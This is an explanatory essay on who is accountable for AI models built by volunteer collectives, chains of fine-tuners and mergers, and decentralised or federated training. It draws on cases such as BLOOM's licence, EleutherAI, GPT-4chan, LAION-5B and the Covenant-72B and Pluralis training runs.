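# Who Is Accountable for AI Models Made by Volunteers, Collectives and Chains of Modifiers

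## What does accountability mean when many people made the model?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train the best-known AI models and put their names on them, so a person harmed by one at least knows where to complain. Many other models have no single maker. Volunteers may train one together, contributors may lend their own computers to a shared training run, or strangers who never speak to one another may alter and combine published models. When such a model does harm, it is often unclear who had a duty to make it safe, who must explain what went wrong, who has to pay, and who could have prevented it.

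A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers (often billions) that a computer adjusts during training until the model does its task well. Anyone with the file of weights and a suitable machine can run the model. If the public can download that file, the model is open-weight, whatever the licence says about use. Developers usually put the file on a hosting platform, a website such as Hugging Face that stores models for others to download. The platform's staff can take a model's page down, but they cannot delete the copies people already have.

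Training a large model from scratch costs more than most people can afford, so they start from someone else's base model. They may fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own examples, such as medical notes or conversations in Estonian. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, distinguish it from configuration, where a developer leaves the weights alone and adjusts what surrounds them, such as the standing instructions or the filters on answers. They also point out that whoever picks a base model takes on its limitations, its licence terms and a dependence on people upstream. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually with little or no further training. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. People also fine-tune and merge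 models that were themselves fine-tuned or merged. The sequence from the base model to the model in use is called a derivation chain, with upstream developers near its start and downstream developers near the product.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Writers on the subject use three overlapping terms: moral responsibility, liability and accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, moral responsibility covers both who was at fault for an accident and what duties someone has from now on. Liability is narrower, and means a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it. A careless programmer can be morally at fault even if no court hears of it, and an employer can owe damages for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and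 impose consequences. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* treats liability as a part of accountability. For models without a single maker it is better to separate the two, because the person who could explain a failure is often not the person who could pay for it.

Much of the AI literature borrows its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever receives the explanation, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional association or a journalist. Consequences may be formal, like a fine, or informal,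 like a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. But Bovens insists that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only choosing to give out information.

He also argues that transparency does not amount to accountability, because openness does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum. This is a problem for open projects, since a volunteer group may publish its data, code and the minutes of every meeting without any particular person or body being entitled to question it.

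Applying the scheme to an AI model means settling who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequences. Bovens also distinguishes between reasons for answering. Some actors must answer because the forum has formal power over them, which he calls vertical accountability. Others answer voluntarily because they feel morally obliged to, which he calls horizontal accountability. When volunteers reply to bug reports or publish test results, their accountability often looks horizontal. Bovens doubts that such voluntary arrangements always count as full accountability, since they often lack judgement and sanctions.

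The person held accountable need not be the one who caused the harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, note that a society may designate someone who has wealth, a high position in an organisation or the ability to explain what happened. But according to *Owning Decisions*, which follows the philosopher Gary Watson, it is unfair to hold people accountable unless they knew what they were doing and had control over it. When a model has only one maker, that maker tends to have the knowledge, the control and the money.

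### The problem of many hands

Political theorists met this difficulty in government long before programmers did. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, discussed this as the problem of many hands and rejected the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody. He preferred to judge each person by two tests. As Thompson (2017) restates them in *Designing Responsibility*, individuals are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

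Accountability for a model made by many people depends largely on which excuses we accept. To the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", Thompson replies that if it clears one person, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. It does not excuse an executive who should have known that blunders of a certain kind were probable, even if he or she did not foresee the particular one. This applies with some force to open models, because whoever publishes weights can be almost certain that some stranger will alter them, even without knowing which one.

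Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of the shares. He proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee an organisation's structure, so that next time someone can be blamed for leaving a known defect in place. He notes the irony that this involves even more people.

The remedy needs an organisation that can appoint an overseer, and so do most of the strategies Bovens lists for a forum facing many hands. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, which works if it is a legal body. It can hold the top official to account, if there is one. It can pick any member to answer for all, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions except in small bodies of equals, such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each person by what that person did. Only the last strategy is available for strangers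 who have merely used one another's files, and it depends on records. Ojewale and colleagues describe how poor the records can be even inside a single bank or hospital, where evidence of which version was running and who approved it is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in the mid-1990s. She counted it among four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and an industry that owned software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, summarise her argument as showing that the problem arises at four levels. No one person in a company decides everything about a program; separate teams, some outside the company, write its modules; the program depends on other programs; and it runs on hardware that can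 also fail.

Machine learning makes this worse in two ways, they argue. First, a model passes through stages, from defining the task and choosing data to training, comparing candidates and monitoring the selected model. Each stage may have its own staff, and developers go through the stages repeatedly. A bias can enter with the dataset and grow when someone else selects the final model. Second, developers build on pre-trained models, such as Google's language model BERT, which are themselves the work of many people. Smaller firms use these models as they are or fine-tune them. The makers design them for general use, and each firm applies them to a specific one. If the makers said too little about intended use, they may share the blame for a resulting harm.

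Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think tracing such harms is a technical challenge that people can meet. That seems right when a firm keeps good logs, but more doubtful when an unknown person has altered, renamed and uploaded a model file.

### Where developers themselves put the responsibility

Tracing who made a model is only part of the problem if the people along the chain do not think safety is their job. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included four researchers at three universities, seven contributors to six open-source projects, and employees of eight companies ranging from small start-ups to multinationals. All but one were men.

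The participants readily agreed that AI can do harm, but they almost always left the work of dealing with it to someone else. Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Those who made general tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared himself to the maker of a machine that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components disclaimed full responsibility for the framework he built on, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and put the final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. Even near the end of the chain, the technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme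 managers stood between him and the users.

In open source a principle reinforced the habit. One participant took the lack of control over users to be the whole point of it.

Yet some people in the same interviews did act. One team removed parts of its toolkit that made it too easy to go from detecting faces to recognizing whose they were, though it knew a determined user could still train a system to do this. Another team let a project lapse after one member watched the client's footage of garment workers on fifteen-hour days and realized the software would count their rest as idleness. So when people said they couldn't control how their work was used, they sometimes meant only that they couldn't control it completely, which is a much weaker excuse.

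The study reports the beliefs of 27 people and should not be used to estimate how common those beliefs are. Only seven of the participants were open-source contributors, and the study predates much of the current trade in merged language models. *No One to Blame* (2026) cites the finding in support of its point that accountability is diluted both within and between organisations. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would make a fault easy to isolate and correct. This is compatible with the finding, because developers divide up their duties as though the parts were separate even though they are not. Merging is the extreme case, because averaging the parent models leaves no boundary between them in the file.

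Widder and Nafus sketch three responses. Developers could add what they know to a model card, the document that describes a model's purpose, tests and limits, and pass it along. Suppliers and customers could write obligations into contracts and question each other. Or developers could give up general-purpose parts and build with the people who will use the system or be affected by it. Strangers on a hosting platform don't negotiate contracts and seldom meet their users, so they are left mostly with the model card. In the interviews, some teams handed the chore of writing model cards to contractors.

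### Collectives, shared training and derivation chains

"No single maker" covers three situations, and the hands are many in a different sense in each.

A collective such as BigScience or EleutherAI works under a common name. Its members can talk to one another, and at some point somebody decides to publish. An outsider can at least contact the group by name, though it may be hard to learn which member did what or whether the group is a legal entity.

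In shared training, many people contribute to a single training run. They may each do part of the computation on their own machines over the internet (decentralised training), or train the model on their own data and send in only the resulting changes (federated learning). All the contributions are combined in the same weights. A contributor may never see the other participants' data and may be unable to test the finished model. The people who wrote the software and started the run may own very few of the computers.

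In a derivation chain, separate authors each finished something and published it, so it is usually easier to say what each one did, if the records survive. But they have no agreement with one another and don't even know one another, so nobody is in charge of the whole, and what one developer learned about a danger may not reach the next. The situations also combine, as when a collective trains its model on borrowed computers and strangers then fine-tune the result.

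### The case of A, B and C

In an invented case, a collective of volunteers (A) trains a base model and publishes the weights on a hosting platform. A hobbyist (B), known there only by a pseudonym, fine-tunes A's model and uploads the new version. A small company (C) merges B's version with another fine-tune, made by someone C has never met, and sells a home cleaning and repair assistant that runs on the merged model. A customer asks the assistant how to clear a drain. She follows the advice, mixes two chemicals and injures her lungs.

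A knew its training data and its test results, in which the model usually warned against mixing chemicals. It knew that people would modify the model, but had never heard of B or C. It controlled the training, the model card and the decision to publish, but since then it has controlled only its own page. A could have tested more, warned more plainly or kept the weights private, but once it had published them, it could not have stopped this particular sale.

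B knew that the fine-tuning data consisted of short, direct answers with the caveats removed. B did not check whether the model still gave warnings after fine-tuning, and did not know about any product. B controlled the choice of examples, the upload and its description, and earned nothing from them. B could have tested the model with a few dangerous questions or noted that nobody had.

C knew what the product was for and that ordinary householders would rely on it, but not B's name or what B had trained on. C chose both parent models, merged them and set the filters, and it can still change or withdraw the product. Before the sale, C tested whether the answers were helpful but never tried a question about mixing chemicals.

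Nobody has yet established where the warning disappeared. B's training examples or the merge may have removed it, or A's original model might have failed to give it in response to the customer's exact wording.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which is about what businesses that use AI can fairly answer for, proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It also gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the end of the chain: suppliers keep it confidential, they do not know that they created the risk, or the risk arises only when their separate technologies interact. The last two may both apply here, but confidentiality does not. C had the most control and the greatest capacity to prevent harm. No one can rank the three by contribution until somebody tests the models. Knowledge was divided among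 them: A knew about the original warnings, B about the missing caveats, and C about the drains.

Each can also use one of Thompson's excuses. A can say that it could not foresee a drain-cleaning assistant, B that a hundred other hobbyists were uploading much the same thing, and C that it did not know what B had done to the model. The reply to B's excuse has already been given. Whether A's and C's excuses hold depends on how much care one may expect from volunteers and from a small firm. The customer has a receipt from C and does not know A or B.

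## How have volunteer collectives handled responsibility?

A collective that trains a model has to decide who may publish it and who will be responsible for it afterwards. BigScience and EleutherAI, the two best-known collectives to have trained large language models, took almost opposite approaches. BigScience wrote a charter, a plan for its data and a new licence, but never became a legal entity. EleutherAI started as a chat server with few formal rules and later became a non-profit with paid staff.

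### BigScience and the company behind it

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company that runs the hosting platform, and the people in charge of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) is the participants' own account. The founders objected that private companies were training the largest language models without oversight from other researchers or the people most likely to be hurt. The French state granted the computing time. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model, the founding members came from Hugging Face and the French language-technology community, and the project soon opened to others. Over 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the published results for only 365 of them.

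The volunteers formed 30 working groups. Some designed and trained the model, while others dealt with evaluation, data, carbon emissions or law. The groups made decisions by consensus. Before going ahead with a decision, a group had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by it or who knew the subject.

The members also adopted an ethical charter by questionnaire, so that people with no time for the debates could still take part. The charter, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), makes contributors accountable both as individuals and as "a collective research entity". By Bovens's definition this accountability is thin, because the charter names no forum that could question a contributor and no consequence that could follow. Pistilli and colleagues concede that a charter is hard to enforce on its own, and think it needs to be paired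 with a binding document such as a licence.

*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) describes a governance structure for the training data that was meant to work across countries, with a standard agreement between data owners and data hosts. Ideally, a project sets such rules before it collects data. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, and Akiki and colleagues admit that the groups had to do much of this work in parallel, with mixed success.

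Participants asked several times whether BigScience should become a legal entity. Becoming one would have taken too long, and staying informal let people with jobs in industry join without asking their managers to approve a consortium. But companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part, and the project could neither pay its contributors nor cover expenses such as data fees. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without that help.

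*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects, reports that Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say in BigScience. It also reports that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full-time. This is not strong evidence, because there were so few interviews per project, but it fits what BigScience participants wrote about deadlines. BigScience's rule was to decide by consensus, with a company executive deciding as a last resort, but an outsider reading the charter or the licence would learn only about the consensus.

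### How the BLOOM licence works, and whether anyone has used it

In July 2022 the project published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Before the release, members assembled a set of tests, including some for social bias. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) warned in *Social Context of LLMs*, a later post in the series already mentioned, that such tests can expose severe bias but cannot prove its absence. In the model card of 6 July 2022, the project declared medical, legal, political and financial uses out of scope and promised further results once the evaluation was complete, so the testing was apparently unfinished days before the release.

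Members first considered banning commercial use. They gave this up because they could not define exactly what counted as commercial, and because harm often has little to do with whether a use makes money. Instead they wrote a Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, which lets anyone use, change and share the model except for listed purposes. BLOOM's licence lists 13, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassment, impersonation, giving medical advice, and predicting who will commit a crime.

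The restrictions are meant to apply to everyone who receives the model. Anyone who downloads BLOOM accepts them. Anyone who then shares the model, or offers it as an online service, must include the same restrictions as an enforceable provision in the next user's terms, provide a copy of the licence and mark any changed files. These duties also cover fine-tuned versions and separate models trained to imitate BLOOM's output. Users are responsible for what they generate. The contributors offer no warranty and exclude liability to the licensee as far as the law allows. Whether an injured third party could sue individual members depends on local law.

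If A, the collective in the invented case, had used this licence, B would have had to pass the licence on and mark the altered files, but not explain what the fine-tuning had done. C would have had to bind its customers to the same terms. The accident probably wouldn't have broken any of the 13 restrictions. They are aimed mainly at people who use a model for a bad purpose, which nobody in the case did, and they don't cover bad advice about a blocked drain.

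Enforcing BLOOM's license is harder still. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", who never formed a body that could hire a lawyer. The license defines "licensor" to include anyone who holds rights in the model or distributes it, so perhaps a single contributor or Hugging Face could sue, but they would need a legal right to enforce. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that under American law copyright probably does not cover weights, because they are functional, and that without copyright there may be nothing to license. A claim for breach of contract might remain, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright does not protect, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

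Licences may be easier to enforce in other jurisdictions. Pistilli and colleagues point out that German courts and an American appeal court have treated breaches of open-source licences as copyright infringement. But those cases concerned program code, and the claim to copyright is much stronger for code than for model weights.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator who had gone to court for money or an injunction over such terms, though a few had suspended accounts. Violations were common. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a similar licence, which Henderson and Lemley read as forbidding fake sexual images of real people, but many users made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, not the models' makers, sued websites that offered to make such images. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures forbid bad uses than rely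 on private terms.

Developers have still adopted these licences widely. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, found RAIL licences on 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and on 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. One of the four developers they interviewed said that writing custom terms "would have required resources that we didn't have", which must be true of most volunteer groups. By May 2025 the share had fallen to 12.1%, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), but there were so many more models by then that the licences probably covered more of them than before. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, put use restrictions on its V3 model and none on its later R1. Several of these researchers helped to devise RAIL licences,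 which gives some weight to their criticism that courts had not tested the restrictions and that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking".

Pistilli and colleagues defend the licence on other grounds. They hope that repetition will turn its restrictions into a custom, much as programmers came to respect the terms of the main open-source licences whether or not anyone threatened to sue. That could happen, but the restrictions were written for people who don't care about their standing among other developers, and a custom doesn't restrain those people.

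### EleutherAI, from chat server to non-profit

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described but not published. Members describe the group in *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). Most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They met on the chat platform Discord, where almost all of their discussion was public. The group had no formal membership, and anyone who took part could call themselves a member.

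A project began when someone had a question, often about newly published work, and ran the first experiments alone. If others became interested, that person recruited volunteers. Once the plan was clear enough, the members could ask for time on the group's shared machines, which came from donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave, Google's TPU Research Cloud and Stability AI. Presumably whoever granted these requests could also refuse them, and so prevent a large model from being made. Phang and colleagues do not name that person or give the criteria.

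EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo, then GPT-J with six billion weights, then GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. Each was among the largest publicly available English language models of its kind when it was released. Keeping volunteers was difficult, and some lost interest, delivered late or never delivered. This is a nuisance in research but more serious in safety work, because nobody can order a volunteer to finish a test or to answer a complaint two years later.

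Connor Leahy, a co-founder, explained in a 2021 essay why the group released models. He thought OpenAI had done most of the damage by publishing its paper on GPT-3, which showed every well-funded laboratory what to build. He also thought safety researchers outside those laboratories badly needed a large model whose internals they could study. The first argument is close to the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, which Thompson rejects. The second is better because it claims a benefit that would not have come about otherwise. Neither argument supports publishing a model more dangerous than those already in circulation.

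Phang and colleagues accept that some things should stay private. They say members thought hard before each major release. By their account, though, a group working in public could not examine every conversation as carefully, and it relied on members' judgment about what to share. EleutherAI's researchers have since tried a more technical safeguard, filtering text on dangerous subjects out of the training data.

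In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute, with Stella Biderman, one of its leading members, as executive director. It was still active when Linåker and colleagues published their interviews in 2025. Volunteers still start their own projects and sometimes lead an official one when no employee has time, but staff decide what goes into the two software libraries that other developers depend on most. "We value community input," the EleutherAI interviewee said, but "we are the decision makers". The interviewee was explaining how the staff keep the software consistent, so the remark is only indirect evidence about who would hold back a dangerous model. Still, outsiders now have an organisation to contact. The interviewee had also watched BigScience at work and found its committees slow because they produced compromise more than agreement.

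| | BigScience | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | None | None until 2023, then a non-profit |
| Funding and computers | French public supercomputer; staff from Hugging Face | Donated money and computing; paid staff since it became a non-profit |
| Who could stop a release | The working groups by consensus; in practice Hugging Face's chief scientific officer | At first unclear; now probably the non-profit's core team |
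| Safety work before release | Bias tests, a model card, a licence with banned uses | Debate before major releases; model cards with warnings; no banned uses for GPT-J |
| Where to complain | An email address on BLOOM's model card | Public chat channels; later also the non-profit |

No particular person at BigScience, or at EleutherAI before 2023, had a duty to reply to a complaint, though it might well have reached someone who cared about it.

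### Two later projects that wrote more down

BigCode, a successor to BigScience that trained models to write code, published a governance card in 2023 describing who ran the project, who paid for it and how it treated the programmers whose code it used. Two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, backed the project. The card names the steering committee's joint leaders as Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face and Harm de Vries of ServiceNow.

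BigCode also improved on the BLOOM licence. According to Pistilli and colleagues, anyone who shares a modified BigCode model must document the changes and supply a model card at least as good as the original. Under that rule, B would have had to describe the fine-tuning, and C might have read before the sale that B had trained the model on answers without caveats.

Marin, a current project that began at Stanford University, keeps fuller records. Linåker and colleagues describe it as an open laboratory in which the whole research process is visible from the first day. Contributors propose changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and others review them there. An investigator could later see who proposed a change and who approved it, though the records alone would not oblige anyone to answer questions.

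### GPT-4chan

The first serious public test came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a section of the message board 4chan that was notorious for racism and abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan. He let bots running the model post on the same board tens of thousands of times over a few days, without telling users they were arguing with a machine. He also put the weights on Hugging Face.

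Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads within days of Kilcher's video about it. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, wrote on the model's page that the company did not support the experiment and would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. Percy Liang, who now leads Marin, and the political theorist Rob Reich, both of Stanford, drafted a statement condemning the deployment, and several hundred researchers signed it. Kilcher replied that nobody had pointed to any actual harm. The main consequence for him was bad publicity, and copies of the model remained in circulation.

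Critics blamed Kilcher and mostly left EleutherAI alone. That seems fair as far as control goes, since EleutherAI had no means of stopping a hateful version once the weights were public. But it could easily have foreseen one. It had released GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits any use, and had warned in the model card that the model could produce offensive text and advised users to have a person check the output.

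A RAIL licence would have given Hugging Face a clearer reason to act, but it would not have made the company act much faster or retrieved the copies. Kilcher's bots would have immediately broken BLOOM's RAIL licence, which forbids spreading generated text without a clear notice that a machine wrote it.

Kilcher's use of his own name did make him answerable. Journalists and researchers could question him, he had to defend himself, and he had a reputation to lose. In the invented case, B uses a pseudonym, so there would have been no identifiable person to address in a public statement of this kind.

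### LAION-5B

LAION is a German non-profit association, run largely by volunteers, that makes datasets for training AI. In 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images, each with a caption. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained early versions on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse online, reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse. Outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them.

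LAION withdrew the dataset as the report came out and published a cleaned version eight months later, at the end of August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. The links had been public for well over a year before the withdrawal, and neither step affected the copies that others had made or the models already trained on the data. Thiel urged sites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway, which helped make Stable Diffusion 1.5, took it off Hugging Face in the same week that the cleaned dataset appeared and described this as a routine retirement.

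Much of the blame fell on LAION. Ignorance is a weak excuse for the association, because in 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues had reported pornography and images of rape in an earlier, smaller LAION dataset. LAION did take some precautions, including releasing a detector for sexual content, which Phang and colleagues mention. But only after Thiel's report did it match its links against child-protection organisations' lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which is a different and more reliable check. The companies that trained on LAION's dataset could have run the same check. As in Widder and Nafus's interviews, each party could assume that cleaning the data was someone else's job.

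Because LAION has a legal form, a photographer could sue the association itself, and it could answer as an organisation. He did not have to find out which volunteer had written the download script. The suit, filed in Hamburg and unrelated to the abuse images, was over LAION's copying of a picture while it assembled a dataset. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker*, the appeal court ruled for LAION, finding that exceptions in EU copyright law for text and data mining covered what it had done, and the photographer has since appealed to Germany's Federal Supreme Court.

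### Who owns the release decision?

In both failures, whoever controlled the download page acted within days, but by then other people had copies. A collective has far more power over its model before publication than after it, so it matters a good deal whether one person or body has the authority to delay a release and the duty to explain why it was approved.

Apparently, the chief scientific officer of Hugging Face approved BLOOM's release and BigScience did not tell the public. The model card could have said in one line who approved the release and would answer questions about it. That might also have changed the decision a little, since someone whose name is on the approval has a reason to ask whether the evaluation is finished.

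Naming a responsible person could deter volunteers. Akiki and colleagues found that informality was part of what drew people in, and a volunteer may refuse a role that attracts complaints and perhaps lawsuits. A named person can also become a scapegoat for work that hundreds did. Both worries are weaker if the named owner is an organisation, which can carry insurance and continue after individual members lose interest. But LAION was an organisation, with a name and an address, and still published the links. Being the named owner did not make LAION check the dataset more carefully, though it did mean that somebody withdrew it on the day of the report and then spent eight months repairing it. Two failures are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a named owner helps more with repair than with prevention, unless the owner must also state which tests were done before release.

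The owner must also still exist after the model is released. BigScience held its closing workshop on 27 May 2022 and released BLOOM in early July. By then the organised project was over and the collective responsible for the model had largely dispersed, though several working groups were still finishing their tasks. Hugging Face remained and still hosts the weights. If A breaks up in the same way, the customer's lawyer may find only a charter, a licence and an unmonitored email address.

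## Who is in control when training is spread across contributors?

BigScience had hundreds of contributors but trained its model on one French supercomputer, whose administrators could have ended the run by switching it off. Several newer projects instead train on computers that contributors connect over the internet. The organisers' technical reports describe a good deal of control over this kind of training, although supporters often say it has no central point of control. If the supporters are right, there is nobody to ask for a safety test, a later release date or a halt.

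### How low-communication training works

A model learns in small steps. At each step, the computer reads a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To speed up training, a developer can put a copy of the model on each of many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training) and give each copy different text. The GPUs average their adjustments after every step so that the copies stay identical.

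In a data centre the averaging is quick, but over the internet it can take much longer than the training step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and the exchange takes 60, so the GPUs work only about 6% of the time. If they exchange results every 500 steps instead, or roughly every 33 minutes, they work more than 97% of the time. But copies of the model trained separately for that long can drift apart. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, controls the drift with two update rules, one for each participant's local steps and another for applying the combined result to the shared model.

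Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run of this type that produced a language model with 72 billion weights. Covenant AI, the company behind the Templar training network, organised it. Each round began with every participant holding the same weights, θ. Participant number r trained for 30 steps on its share of the text and ended up with slightly different weights, θᵣ. Its update was the difference:

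Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Sending 72 billion numbers would have taken too long, so the participant sent only the 64 largest in every block of 4,096, rounded them coarsely, and saved most of the remainder to add to its next update. This made the message more than 146 times smaller. Everybody then downloaded the accepted updates, averaged them and moved the shared weights by the result:

new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

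Here R is the number of accepted updates, and α, which was 1 for most of the run, sets how far the weights move. A round took about 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, after which every participant again had the same complete model.

A home computer cannot hold a model of that size, so some projects split the model up. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a run in which their company, Pluralis Research, divided a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine held one stage. A routing program sent it the previous stage's output and passed its result to a machine holding the next stage. Every 20 steps, machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time. Each contributor had only a fragment of the model, and a fragment cannot answer a question by itself.

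### When the data stay with contributors too

Federated learning uses similar arithmetic for a different purpose. Suppose several hospitals want a shared model but are not allowed to share patients' records. A coordinator sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages these changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the updated model for another round.

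In the Covenant and Pluralis runs, the organisers chose the training text. In federated learning, each contributor chooses the data, or at least is the only one who can see them, so the coordinator cannot check them for errors or malicious examples. The coordinator still has most of the control, because it decides which updates to accept and when to stop, and usually has the finished weights. Some projects replace the coordinator with direct exchanges between contributors, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several such systems.

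Kryś and colleagues think the method could allow training on data that people would never hand to an AI company, such as private conversations or recordings from cars, and could let countries cooperate without sending data abroad. They see this as the area where decentralised training may have an advantage over ordinary training.

### The largest runs so far

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind as of March 2026. They tested it against two earlier internet-trained models and several conventional ones on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%. The table adds the later Pluralis run, which was not part of that comparison. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

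| Model | Organiser | Weights | Tokens | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved only; up to 14 sites at once | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research's Psyche network | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open; at least 70 | 67.1% |
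| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Open to suitable machines; 330 of them | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B (2023), for comparison | Meta | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One company | 65.6% |

Consilience did no better than guessing, but the test used a checkpoint from its first run, and training was continuing. Covenant-72B was a real advance. It roughly matched Meta's model after training on little more than half as much text, though it did somewhat worse on several other tests. But Meta's model dates from 2023, and the leading commercial models of 2026 are far ahead of both it and Covenant-72B.

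"Open" also needs qualification. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, and the network rewarded participants for useful work. Few of them can have been volunteers in the way BigScience's members were. Pluralis came closer to the popular picture of open training, since most of its contributors' machines had consumer GPUs. Over 40 days there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures, and the run processed text 63% as efficiently as a conventional cluster would have.

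### A coordinator in every run

Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. They add that no project had fully achieved decentralised training by 2025. Judging by the two big runs of 2026, that is still true.

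Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reports that Prime Intellect let people join INTELLECT-1 only through its own platform, by renting GPUs it had selected. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that computers on the Psyche network communicate directly with one another, but only approved participants could take part in the Consilience run.

Avraham and colleagues write early in Pluralis's report that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster, but later that "this run was not decentralized". The second statement fits the details better. Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps. It then kept the first and last stages on its own machines, put four more machines in each of the other stages, and let only its own machines do the averaging. A program called the Authorizer checked each applicant's hardware, connection, identity and software before admitting them.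 It issued short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by declining to renew them.

Covenant AI left more to an automatic procedure. A validator program tested updates on small samples of text to measure whether each one improved the model's predictions. It gave a negative score to any update that helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, since that suggested copying. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted about 17. Anyone with the hardware could compete, but people still set the rules. Those rules rewarded better prediction rather than safety, so an update that taught the model something dangerous could score well if it also helped with ordinary text.

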